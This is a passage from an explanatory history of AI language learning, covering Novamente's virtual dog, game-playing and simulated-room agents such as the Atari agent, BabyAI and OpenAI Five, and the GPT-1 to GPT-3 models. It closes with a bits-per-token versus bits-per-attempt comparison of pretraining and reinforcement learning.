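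So he planned to put the program in control of a simulated or real body, talk to it about everything, including what it was currently doing, and give it as much prepared knowledge as it could use. He called this "impure" embodiment, or post-embodiment, because the program wouldn't have to learn everything through its body. His plan falls between the two routes, but closer to the embodiment-first one.

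Goertzel also saw that the plan might fail because his system would acquire words and perceptions separately, whereas a child's words grow out of perception and so fit with it. The program might form one set of patterns from seeing balls change hands and another from reading about giving, and never connect them. He believed his design could handle this, and said the next few years would show whether he was right. By June 2004, his team had written about half the program and had only begun to feed it sentences. They had started connecting it to a simulated world the month before.

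### Teaching a dog to sit

By 2007 Novamente had settled on virtual pets and planned to release them in online worlds such as Second Life, where people meet and build things through characters called avatars. Goertzel told UgoTrade, in *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), that the company chose this approach because a simulated body costs far less than a robot and an online world is full of people who might teach a pet for fun. He also expected them to pay for the pets. He told the BBC the same year that his company had "a pretty fully functioning animal brain".

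The pets had built-in goals, which Digital Trends listed as food, exercise, new experiences, avoiding danger, and rewards and affection from people. These goals served the same purpose as the chemicals in Steve Grand's norns. Novamente's dog also recorded everything that happened to it and searched the record for sequences of events and actions that tended to come before it met a goal.

Suppose a hungry dog wanders past its bowl just as someone walks in and feeds it. If this happens a few times, the search finds the pattern, and the dog starts to go and touch its bowl whenever a person enters the room, though nobody has taught it to beg. Goertzel considered this a rudimentary gesture and thought that language might eventually develop from such gestures, as it does in small children.

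Deliberate teaching worked differently. In March 2008, *New Scientist* described a demonstration in an article later reposted by a robotics blog as *Virtual pets that can learn* (2010). The teacher first typed that he was going to teach the virtual dog to sit. The dog took this to mean that there was a new thing called "sit" and that it should watch what the teacher did next.

The teacher's avatar then sat down. Second Life gave the dog the three-dimensional coordinates of everything nearby, so it could locate the avatar's legs directly. A real robot would have had to find them in a camera image, from whatever angle it was standing at. Goertzel had also programmed the dog to match a person's leg movements to movements of its own legs.

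It then had to discover which parts of the performance mattered. At first it lay down, and the teacher said "No!" It varied its attempts slightly, keeping changes that brought praise and dropping those that brought a scolding, until it folded its hind legs and sat. Novamente's team used the same method to teach it to fetch, to kick and dribble a ball, and to do a short dance.

Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents*, called this teaching method "imitation, reinforcement and correction". They described it in terms of simulated evolution, which Karl Sims had also used, but their program evolves small procedures for moving the body. Part of a procedure's score comes from how closely it resembles the teacher's example, so the program can reject many bad procedures without consulting the teacher. Praise then determines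 whatever the example doesn't specify. This handles the problem of sparse rewards well, because a dog that starts from a demonstration is nearly right on its first attempt.

The demonstration was less convincing as a step towards general intelligence. The programmers had supplied the desire for praise, the coordinates and the match between human and canine legs, so the dog had fairly little left to learn. The article gives no figures for how many attempts a trick took or how often the dog failed to learn one. Deb Roy, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *New Scientist* that he found the ideas lovely and powerful, but he asked what results showed that Goertzel's team was getting further than others who had tried similar things. He also worried that people would get tired of training their pets. Novamente's answer was to pool what all the dogs learned on its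 servers, so that once one dog learned a trick, the others would pick it up more easily.

### "Grab it"

The later version of the dog ran on OpenCog, an open-source collection of AI software that Goertzel's team had released for other researchers to build on. A component called the PetBrain controlled the dog. *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, by Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues, describes how the PetBrain used the dog's surroundings to understand English.

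In one example, a player types "From here I can see a tree and a ball" and then "Grab it." The word "it" could refer to either the tree or the ball.

The PetBrain first worked out the grammar and identified "it" as the thing to grab. A standard method, which the linguist Jerry Hobbs had published in 1978, then searched the recent sentences for nouns that agreed with "it" and ranked the tree first and the ball second. A program with only text might have chosen the tree. The PetBrain checked each candidate against its information about the objects around the dog. It rejected the tree because the dog couldn't pick it up, then moved on to the ball.

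The PetBrain still had to decide which ball the sentence meant. It stored the idea of a ball separately from each ball the dog had come across. It listed the balls that fitted the sentence and that the dog could fetch, then chose the nearest. This linked the word "ball" to a specific object that the dog could run to and pick up, which is a simple kind of symbol grounding.

SHRDLU had checked its table of blocks in much the same way. The dog's world was larger and other people could move things in it, but both programs used their surroundings to help choose between readings that the grammar had already produced. The paper gives no indication that the dog learned about trees by tugging at them.

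The dog could also answer simple questions. If a player asked what was next to the tree, the PetBrain turned the question into a pattern with a gap in it, searched the dog's memory for a fact that filled the gap, and replied that the red ball was next to the tree. If it found nothing, it said "I don't know". When it found the fact but couldn't put it into English, it said "I know the answer, but I don't know how to say it". It handled yes-or-no questions more crudely, answering "no" whenever it failed to find a match, even if the dog just hadn't noticed the thing in question.

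People had built almost all of this language ability by hand. An existing grammar program from Carnegie Mellon University first analyzed the sentences. Hand-written rules then revised the result, and others turned it into abstract relations, using a database of typical situations that linguists had compiled. To produce answers, another set of hand-written rules worked in the opposite direction. The program drew on experience only at the end, when it looked for sentences it had met before with a similar structure and reused their form. Goertzel and colleagues said that the rules were a stopgap and that a powerful system would have to learn them.

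The dog learned tricks but not English, and Novamente never tested the claim that language can grow out of a body's experience. The team had both halves of Goertzel's 2004 plan running side by side and had connected them by linking nouns to objects. It had not shown that a dog with a year's experience of fetching balls would understand the word "fetch" any better than one that had just been switched on.

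### Parrots, infants and a preschool

The Escapist reported in 2007 that Novamente planned to follow its dogs with more intelligent creatures, such as talking parrots and babies. People have little reason to talk at length to a dog that obeys commands, but they would expect a parrot to talk and would forgive its mistakes. Thousands of players could teach the parrots words, and with pooled memory each parrot would benefit from the others' lessons. A virtual infant would come next and learn language more or less as a child does. Goertzel's *A pragmatic path toward endowing virtually-embodied AIs with human-level linguistic capability* (2008) sets out this route, which starts with simple tricks and gestures and aims at ordinary human conversation.

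In 2009 Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed an "AGI preschool" where an infant AI could learn. It would be a virtual room, or a real one for a robot, with areas for activities such as blocks, art, music and stories, as in an ordinary preschool. Teachers would play with the AI and set it tasks that called on many abilities, including language, reasoning, movement, and understanding itself and other people. For example, a teacher might ask it to build a tower, talk about why the tower fell, and then help somebody else build a better one.

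Goertzel and Bugaj preferred a wide and changing mixture of tasks to a single exam, because programmers can write a narrow program to pass almost any fixed test. This was sensible, since programs had won the Loebner Prize with ad hoc tricks, showing that a high score could mean little. But an open-ended preschool also makes it hard to judge how well an AI system is doing, or to compare it with one from another laboratory.

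The online worlds of the time weren't well suited to a young artificial mind either. Goertzel told UgoTrade that they were strong on social life but weak on physics and chemistry. Small children spend much of their day with water, sand, paint, string and food, and Second Life simulated none of these well. His team doubted whether any such world was rich enough, and began using the PetBrain to control a small humanoid robot called Nao as well.

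The parrots, the infants and the preschool's pupils remained plans. The dog still lacked several parts of the design, including ways to form new concepts and to decide what deserved its attention. It couldn't yet draw conclusions beyond what it had directly perceived or heard. Goertzel's timetable left little time to fill these gaps. In 2006 he had given a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning a beneficial transformation of the world by machines far more intelligent than people. He thought this could happen in ten years if everyone really tried. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at a conference three years later he gave it seven years.

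### The forecast that words alone would be slow

Goertzel's forecast about conversation held up. After ten years, HAL's language was still at a baby's level. One possible reason is how little text a trainer can type. A trainer who types 40 words a minute for eight hours every working day produces about five million words a year. By 2020 researchers were training language models on hundreds of billions of words, and typing 200 billion would have taken that trainer more than 40,000 years.

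Programs can learn from words by reading as well as by conversation. Goertzel had ruled out reading for the time being because he assumed that a program had to understand language and the world fairly well before ordinary text could teach it much. That assumption proved wrong, but it seemed reasonable in 2004, when a program was supposed to read a sentence by extracting a fact and storing it. If the program misunderstood the sentence, it would store a false fact, which would then make it misunderstand the next sentence.

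A program that only has to predict the next word can start out knowing nothing, because the text supplies each right answer. It soon learns that "going to" often comes before "be". Much later, learning something about giving helps it predict the next word in sentences like "Ben gave Izabela the ball, so now the ball belongs to". Each small gain in grammar lets it learn more common sense from the text, and each small gain in common sense helps it learn grammar, so neither has to come first. Goertzel had seen that each would help with the other, but he thought someone would have to start the process by hand.

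Half of HAL was a program for predicting the next symbol, the main method behind later language models. Its designers held that learning, prediction and compression were the same thing. But they trained it on one trainer's baby talk, because they were following the way a child learns and believed that a skill comes from practice with a teacher. A library of text wouldn't have been enough in 2001, since both HAL's statistical models and the computers were small. Predicting text led to something like conversation only with much larger neural networks and far more computing power.

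## 2013 to 2019, agents trained in games and simulated rooms

Novamente's virtual dog was given the coordinates of everything around it, and Steve Grand's norns were given the type of object nearby, so neither had to work out what it was looking at. In 2013 DeepMind, a small London company, presented an agent that learned to play video games from the picture on the screen. This revived interest in starting with an agent that perceives and acts, and several groups then tried to teach such agents language.

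### The Atari agent

The games ran on the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent the picture, the changes in the score, a signal when a game ended and the list of possible joystick moves. They didn't tell it what a ball or a submarine was. The agent learned by repeating four steps:

1. Observe. The program shrinks the last four frames to small grey pictures and feeds them to a neural network. It uses several frames because a single one doesn't show which way a ball is moving.
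2. Act. For each possible move, the network estimates how many points the agent will eventually earn if it makes that move and plays well afterwards. The agent usually picks the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random to try something new. At first all its moves are random, and over the first million frames the share falls to one in ten.
3. Receive a reward. The agent gets 1 if the score went up, −1 if it went down and 0 if it stayed the same.
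4. Adjust. The program changes the network's weights slightly to make its estimates more accurate.

The last step needs a target to aim at, but nobody knows in advance how many points a move will eventually bring. The program builds a target from the reward it has just received and the network's own next estimate:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimate for making move a in situation s, r is the reward that followed, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any move in the next situation. The number γ is slightly below 1, so later points count slightly less.

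This rule passes credit backwards in time. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and scores points well after moving the paddle. The network first learns that a ball about to hit a brick is worth something. It then learns that a ball rising towards the bricks is worth nearly as much, and eventually that moving the paddle under a falling ball is valuable too.

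The program also kept the last million frames and trained on random samples from them. Otherwise, an agent that favoured moving left would train mostly on frames showing it on the left side of the screen.

After 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play at normal speed, the agent averaged 168 points in Breakout. An expert human player scored 31 after about two hours of practice. The agent also beat the expert at Pong and at Enduro, a racing game. It did far worse than the expert in games that require longer plans, such as the submarine game Seaquest, where it scored 1,705 and the expert scored 28,010. In 2015 the team published a larger study, of 49 games, in *Nature*.

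*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls it a major achievement to learn a way of playing directly from pixels. In 1990, Rodney Brooks had listed automating the building of new behaviours as an open problem. Now the same program, with almost the same settings, could learn several quite different behaviours without anyone writing them, and could also learn to pick out what it needed to see for each one.

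But it had to be trained from scratch for each game, so a network that had learned Pong couldn't play Breakout. Sparse rewards were also still a problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb, jump and avoid a rolling skull before earning any points, and random moves almost never do all of that. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) got further by starting the agent at points that human players had already reached, so in effect people did some of the exploring for it. No single method succeeded across a standard set of 57 Atari games until 2020.

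### A text world or a video game

Two proposals from Facebook's AI laboratory described how to get from agents like these to general intelligence. In both, an agent would learn language by using it in a simulated world, but the proposals differed on whether the agent should be able to see.

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposed a "kindergarten" made entirely of text. A Learner exchanges messages with a Teacher, which sets tasks and gives rewards, and with an Environment, which describes a simple world of squares, walls and objects. The Teacher is a script that accepts only a few correct responses to each task. It could repeat a lesson millions of times, whereas Ai's trainers had to type every lesson to HAL themselves.

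The Learner would begin by earning rewards for repeating characters and words. The Teacher would then tell it to send the Environment the message "I move", and it would produce gibberish until it found the right string. Later the Learner would earn a reward only if the command worked, so it would get nothing for trying to walk through a wall. The Learner would thus start to connect words with their effects.

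Longer instructions would build on shorter ones. The Teacher might tell the Learner to move and look, then to move and look again, until it saw an apple, then say that this is called "find an apple". One example wouldn't be enough, because the phrase could also mean moving and looking twice. After several examples of different lengths, the Learner should work out that it has to continue until it sees the apple. It would also learn to ask the Teacher for directions, which is much faster than searching at random.

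Mikolov and colleagues had considered starting with video, but thought it would need a lot of equipment, make even simple models slow to train, and make it harder to design tasks that build on one another. They also expected text to eventually give the machine access to most of what people have written down. They admitted that a machine without senses might fail to learn things that people pick up by looking around, and suggested adding simple images later if that happened.

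They thought the Atari agent lacked a way to build new skills out of old ones. They wanted to judge a Learner by how many new tasks it could master in a fixed time, perhaps with a Teacher who spoke a different language, but they had no concrete design for a Learner that could do this. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), a review of plans for human-level AI, likewise found that the roadmap lacked concrete suggestions for some critical elements.

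Their order of learning resembled Ben Goertzel's. The machine would learn from large amounts of ordinary text only after the Teacher had taught it to read. They also doubted that an immense network with a fixed structure, the kind later language models would use, could organise itself usefully, and they preferred one that grew as it learned.

A year later Douwe Kiela, at the same laboratory, and three researchers at Cambridge argued for training agents in video games in *Virtual Embodiment*. They thought a system that learns words only from other words runs into Stevan Harnad's dictionary problem. Adding pictures helps, but unlike a game, a still picture doesn't change over time or respond to what the learner does.

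Simulated worlds can also grow with the agents, and agents can practise together with little supervision, so researchers can try out new ideas quickly. People already spend long periods playing games for fun, so agents could meet human players without anyone hiring teachers. The paper recommended giving the human players a slight advantage so that agents would have something to learn from them.

The paper also proposed a scale of embodiment, which applies to physical and virtual worlds alike:

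- Type 0: Agents interact with the world in basic ways and can read at least part of its true state directly. They don't need to communicate.
- Type 1: Agents can't read the world's state, and may communicate to share what they know about it.
- Type 2: Agents also plan, use strategy and revise their conclusions when they learn something new. They have to share knowledge to do well.
- Type 3: The world involves chance and more than one sense, and agents have to share plans as well as knowledge.
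- Type 4: Agents balance several goals, whose importance depends on the situation and on their current plans.
- Type 5: Agents with several goals communicate about an unpredictable world well enough to form and carry out sophisticated strategies, as animals and people do.

On this scale, Novamente's dog had the access of a Type 0 agent because it could read coordinates, while the Atari agent had only the screen, like a Type 1 agent. Kiela and his co-authors judged that most recent work had not gone beyond Type 1. The scale shows how much was missing, but it also places perception before strategy, an order that turned out to be unnecessary. The paper reported no experiments, so the case for games depended on what other groups could get agents to learn in them.

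### DeepMind's simulated rooms

Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, put a DeepMind agent in a room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction, such as "ladder" or "striped". The agent saw the room as pixels from its own position, and it received a reward for walking to the right object and a penalty for choosing the wrong one. The instructions used 59 words for shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes and relative shades.

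The agent learned nothing from rewards alone, even after millions of attempts. The rewards were too sparse for an agent that didn't yet know how to look at an object, walk towards it or connect it to a word.

The team solved this by also training the agent to make predictions. It had to predict what it would see after each action, so part of the agent was a simple world model. It also had to predict rewards and to predict the instruction word from what it was looking at. These tasks gave the agent something to learn from at every step, as predicting text does for a language model. With them, the agent learned the words.

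The agents spent much of their early training learning to see and move. In another experiment, the team taught 20 new shape words to agents with different amounts of experience. An agent that already knew just two words learned the new ones noticeably faster than a beginner, and agents seemed to learn faster as their vocabulary grew. This supports Goertzel's and Brooks's view that perception and movement help prepare an agent for language, at least for naming things it can see.

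The team then tested whether the agent could follow instructions it had never received. They trained it on most combinations of 40 shapes and 13 colours but held some back. The agent correctly followed instructions that used the missing combinations, much as Harnad's child can recognise a zebra from "horse" and "stripes". It did so even when trained only on two-word phrases, so it must have learned from those phrases what each word contributed. It also applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly. It was less reliable when applying "lighter" and "darker" to new colours, but still did better than chance.

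Longer instructions required a planned series of lessons. To fetch an object from a room with a particular floor colour, the agent had to complete four lessons, each with a bigger layout or more words. Only agents that had mastered one lesson could learn the next. The team also trained one agent to follow several kinds of instruction, including "pick the X object next to the Y object", where the order of the words matters. But that agent had to learn in a single room before it could handle two rooms.

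In 2019 Felix Hill and others at DeepMind reported that agents followed new instructions better when they trained with more objects and words and saw the world from their own viewpoint. An agent that moved around also did better than a network that saw only still pictures of the same things. This is some of the best evidence from the period that acting in a world improves what a system learns about words, though it doesn't show that acting is the fastest way to learn them.

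### BabyAI and the price of a lesson

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, measured how many lessons an agent needs. For *BabyAI*, they built a flat world of square rooms containing balls, boxes, keys and doors. Its language has only about 30 words, but they combine into some 2.5 × 10¹⁹ instructions, such as "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you". The agent receives a grid that lists what is in the 49 squares in front of it, so it doesn't have to interpret pixels.

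The tasks form 19 levels. On the easiest, the agent walks to the only object in a room. On the hardest, it may have to find a key, unlock a door and move things out of the way, even though these steps are not in the instruction. A hand-written program simulates a human teacher and can demonstrate any task.

After a million demonstrations per level, agents succeeded on 100% of attempts at the easiest levels and 77% at the hardest. For six levels, the team also estimated how many lessons an agent needed to succeed 99% of the time. These are five of them:

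| Task | Demonstrations needed | Attempts needed with rewards only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Go to the red ball, among grey boxes | 8,000–12,000 | 16,000–17,000 |
| Go to a named object in one room | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1.1 million |
| Pick up an object described by its position | 204,000–241,000 | 1.4–1.6 million |
| Put one object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2.2–2.7 million |
| Go to a named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341,000–409,000 | 816,000–2.0 million |

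Teaching an agent to go to a named object in one room would take a person more than 300 working days, at one demonstration a minute for eight hours a day. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before people could realistically teach agents.

Better teaching and changes to the agent reduced the training needed, but by far less than a factor of a thousand. Giving demonstrations only for tasks the agent had just failed cut the number needed by a factor of 1.5 to about 4 or 5. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made three small changes to the agent, which cut the attempts it needed by up to two-thirds and raised success on the hardest level to 90.4%.

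BabyAI also tested whether earlier experience helps with later lessons. Agents that had first learned to go to a named object in one room needed about half as many demonstrations as beginners to do the same in a maze. But agents that had first practised walking through a maze to its only object, which requires no language, needed more demonstrations than beginners. This counts against the idea of letting an agent explore first and adding language later, but it is a single result with one type of network, and DeepMind's agents had benefited from early practice that included a little language.

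### Universe

OpenAI, a research laboratory founded in 2015, tried to make game-playing agents less narrow by giving them a wider range of tasks. In December 2016, its *Universe* introduced software that let an agent use a computer as a person does, by viewing the screen's pixels and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The environments ranged from games to websites and other programs, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers* reported that there would be a thousand of them.

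OpenAI wanted one agent to use its experience of familiar environments in difficult new ones. At the time, agents could rarely do this even between two similar tasks. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo told Scientific American (2016) that a network could quickly learn to find its way through a maze, but that if the maze changed colour, "the system is completely lost". OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, told MIT Technology Review that an agent that did well on Universe would be "significantly more intelligent than anything that exists today".

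No such agent appeared. ITPro's *OpenAI teaches artificial intelligence with Universe software* explains that Universe ran each program behind a remote desktop. This made programs easy to add, but they ran at their ordinary speed, so agents collected experience more slowly than in a purpose-built simulator. Most computer tasks also have sparse rewards. An agent that clicks at random will hardly ever book a flight, and it can't read the page to find out how.

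A follow-up project in 2017, World of Bits, trained agents on web tasks, but they still performed far worse than people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on these projects, later judged that they came much too early. OpenAI eventually returned to the idea with an agent built on a language model. This agent completed 87% of tasks in a test on live websites.

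### Thousands of years of practice

OpenAI's other large projects each focused on one skill instead of a variety. OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The program makes around 20,000 decisions in a match of about 45 minutes. It trained by playing against itself, with 80% of its matches against the latest version and the rest against older ones.

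Rewarding OpenAI Five only for winning would have made rewards extremely sparse. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also rewarded it for things like collecting resources, which they chose using their own knowledge of the game. Instead of screen images, the program received about 16,000 values at each step describing what a player could see, because drawing every frame would have taken many times more computation. So OpenAI Five had strategy, which belongs to Type 2 on Kiela's scale, without having learned to see.

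In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although human players abandoned many of those before the end. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the program had by then played for about 45,000 years, at an average of 250 years per day. A professional with 10,000 hours of practice has played for a little over one year. OpenAI had expected to need cleverer methods and was surprised that existing ones worked with enough computing power. It acknowledged that collecting so much experience can be impractical outside a simulation.

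All this practice covered only 17 of the game's 117 characters. When the team tried training the program with 25, it reached about the 95th percentile of players with the added characters after several weeks, but it was learning too slowly to reach professional level before the match.

The other project used a real robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Brooks had warned that programs developed in simulation could fail on real robots, and OpenAI saw this problem when it trained a vision program on uniform simulated images. The program misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees in reality.

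Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, prepared a program for a real cube by varying the simulation it trained in. They changed the cube's size, the friction, the lighting and other properties, and widened the range of variation automatically as the program improved. A program that has coped with thousands of slightly different cubes is more likely to cope with a real one. The program also learned to adjust during an attempt, becoming about 1.6 seconds faster per flip over its first few flips as it picked up how that particular cube behaved.

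The training took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience, on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. In ten trials with the real hand, the best program completed half of a difficult sequence of turns six times and the whole sequence twice. Those trials used a cube with electronic sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the program had to estimate the angles from camera images, it completed half the sequence twice and never finished it. Ordinary software worked out the moves to solve the puzzle, and the network only carried them out.

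The hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove, with some of its fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though nobody had trained it for any of these. This was strong evidence that skills learned in simulation can work on a real body, but every new skill would need its own simulation and months of practice. OpenAI later closed its robotics team.

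### Words tied to actions, in very small worlds

DeepMind's agents had learned both to see a ladder and to connect it with the word "ladder", and they could act on that connection by walking to the right object. Neither HAL nor Novamente's dog had learned both. For a few dozen words, DeepMind's agents met Harnad's requirement that symbols be linked to the senses.

However, the agent could link words only to what the room simulated. The 40 shapes included a fork, a fridge and a cow, and the agent picked up all of them in the same way. It could learn what a fridge looks like, but not that fridges are heavy or cold, or that people keep food in them. To learn these facts through experience, DeepMind's agent would have needed a simulated kitchen with weight, temperature and people who stored food there.

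The experiments with the robot hand and with new instructions both suggested that agents learn more general skills when their training is more varied. But building varied worlds is slow, and DeepMind later turned to worlds that other people had already built. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes agents that follow instructions in a range of commercial video games, including *Goat Simulator 3*.

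## 2018 to 2022, why predicting text made faster progress

In 2018, four researchers at OpenAI trained a neural network, GPT-1, to predict the next token in several thousand books, while DeepMind's agents were still learning to find ladders in simulated rooms. OpenAI then trained larger networks on more text, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. The networks learned skills that nobody had trained separately, and some of the people who had been building agents began to change their minds about where to start.

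### Learning from the next token

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. The training program turns the probability of the token that really came next into a penalty in bits:

penalty = −log₂ P(next token | earlier tokens)

Suppose the text reads "The dog brought back the ball". The penalty is 2 bits if the model gave "ball" a probability of 1 in 4, and about 10 bits if it gave "ball" 1 in 1,000. The program adjusts the weights to make the total penalty smaller.

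All three GPT models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. At each position, a transformer estimates how relevant each earlier token is and takes information directly from the relevant ones. Older networks processed text in order and carried forward a running summary, which tended to lose details from far back. A transformer can only use tokens within a fixed window, which was 512 tokens in GPT-1 and 2,048 in GPT-3.

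Being able to add helps a network predict what follows "17 + 25 =". OpenAI's researchers wanted to find out how many such skills a network would learn from text.

### GPT-1

In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained GPT-1 on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it, giving it a shorter round of training for each task they tested. GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 sets of test questions. For example, it chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier system.

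The team also tested the network before any fine-tuning. To classify a film review as positive or negative, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the network gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. For puzzles modelled on Terry Winograd's sentence about the councillors and the demonstrators, they replaced the pronoun with each of the two candidates and checked which one made the rest of the sentence more probable. The network got steadily better at these tests as pretraining went on, although it was trained only to predict the next token in books.

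### GPT-2

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 without fine-tuning it. They reasoned that ordinary text contains many examples of people carrying out tasks. For example, a journalist might quote a French politician and add a translation, which a network will predict better if it can translate. They considered having the system learn through dialogue, as Ai had taught HAL, but worried that this was too restrictive. The internet held a vast amount of information that was "passively available without the need for interactive communication".

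They collected the text of about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and others had voted for. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights. To get it to do a task, they typed something that would normally come before the answer:

| Task | What the team typed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a passage | The passage, the conversation so far and "A:" | 55 points out of 100, against 89 for people |
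| Translate French into English | Some translated sentences, then a new one and "=" | 11.5 points out of 100 for similarity to human translations, against 33.5 for the best system that learned without translated examples |
| Summarise a news story | The story and "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read" | Barely better than picking three sentences at random |
| Answer general knowledge questions | Some questions with answers, then a new question | 4.1% correct |

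These are poor results, and Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2's performance without task training was "still far from use-able". But it was surprising that it could do the tasks at all. They had tried to remove every page that wasn't in English, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than researchers normally used. On the questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems trained on more than 127,000 questions with answers. It often took shortcuts, though, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage.

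Larger versions did better. The smallest of the four networks answered fewer than 1% of the general knowledge questions correctly, and the largest answered about five times as many.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) focused on whether GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples, usually between 10 and 100, typed in front of the question. The examples were only in its context window and didn't change its weights, so it didn't retain them for the next user.

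When shown examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. Its mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked like those of someone doing the sum. A version with 13 billion weights, compared with 175 billion in the full model, got only about half of the two-digit additions right, so much of this skill appeared between those two sizes.

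The team also tested GPT-3 on tasks that people were unlikely to have written about. It recovered words with random punctuation inserted between their letters about two-thirds of the time. It almost never reversed a word that was spelled backwards, probably in part because it received tokens and not individual letters. When the prompt defined "to screeg" as to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then described going outside for ice cream. The spelling is odd and the grammar doesn't quite match the definition, but the past tense and the sense of a fight are right.

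GPT-3 could learn a word from one definition, while an agent in BabyAI needed at least 149,000 demonstrations to learn to go to a named object in one room. But the BabyAI agent started from nothing, whereas GPT-3 had already been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. GPT-3 also only had to write about sword fights. Still, the comparison shows that pretraining gave OpenAI a network that people could teach new tasks in seconds.

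### Bits per token and bits per attempt

One way to explain the difference in speed is to compare how much information each kind of training supplies. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits. GPT-2's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so learning which one comes next supplies at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, at each position in the text.

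That figure is an upper bound, because tokens are not equally likely. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model using only the frequency of each token could learn about 11 bits from the next one. A model trained on a lot of text can usually predict roughly what comes next, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training.

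Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward supplies much less. An attempt has only two possible results, so it can reveal at most 1 bit, and it reveals that much only if success and failure are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is at most:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An agent that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from failing again:

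| Chance of success | Most an attempt reveals on average | Attempts needed for 1 bit |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 88 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00002 bits | 47,000 |

A robot may also make hundreds of movements before it receives feedback on whether it succeeded, whereas a language model receives feedback on every token it predicts.

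This arithmetic gives only the most a system could learn, and it treats all information as equally useful. Ord points out that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website is worth very little, while knowing whether you succeeded at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Researchers can also reward partial success, as OpenAI did when it rewarded its Dota 2 program for collecting resources.

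In this calculation, learning is slow because rewards are rare, whether or not the agent has a body. DeepMind's agents in simulated rooms learned nothing from rewards alone, but they learned their words once they also had to predict what they would see next. An agent that predicts its own camera images gets far more than 1 bit of information per attempt.

### Ten clicks in a row

Universe, OpenAI's attempt to train agents on ordinary computer programs, illustrates the problem of rare rewards. Suppose booking a flight takes ten clicks, with twenty things to click each time, and the agent gets a reward only after booking the flight. An agent that clicks at random has a 1 in 20 chance of getting each click right, so its chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 20¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. At a thousand attempts per second, it would succeed about once every 320 years, and until then it would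 have no reward to learn from.

Now suppose the agent can read. It has read thousands of pages about booking travel and can use labels such as "Search flights", so at each step it makes the right click 80% of the time. Its chance of getting all ten clicks right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 1 in 9. Each attempt can now supply about half a bit of information, which lets the agent learn by trial and error. Pretraining has made it good enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

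*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, starts from the fact that reinforcement learning works surprisingly well on pretrained models. A model that can barely do a task may do it almost perfectly after a few hundred or a few thousand rounds of training, and even ten rounds can clearly improve it. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well in practice, although this supplies an answer at every token and would work better if only the number of bits mattered.

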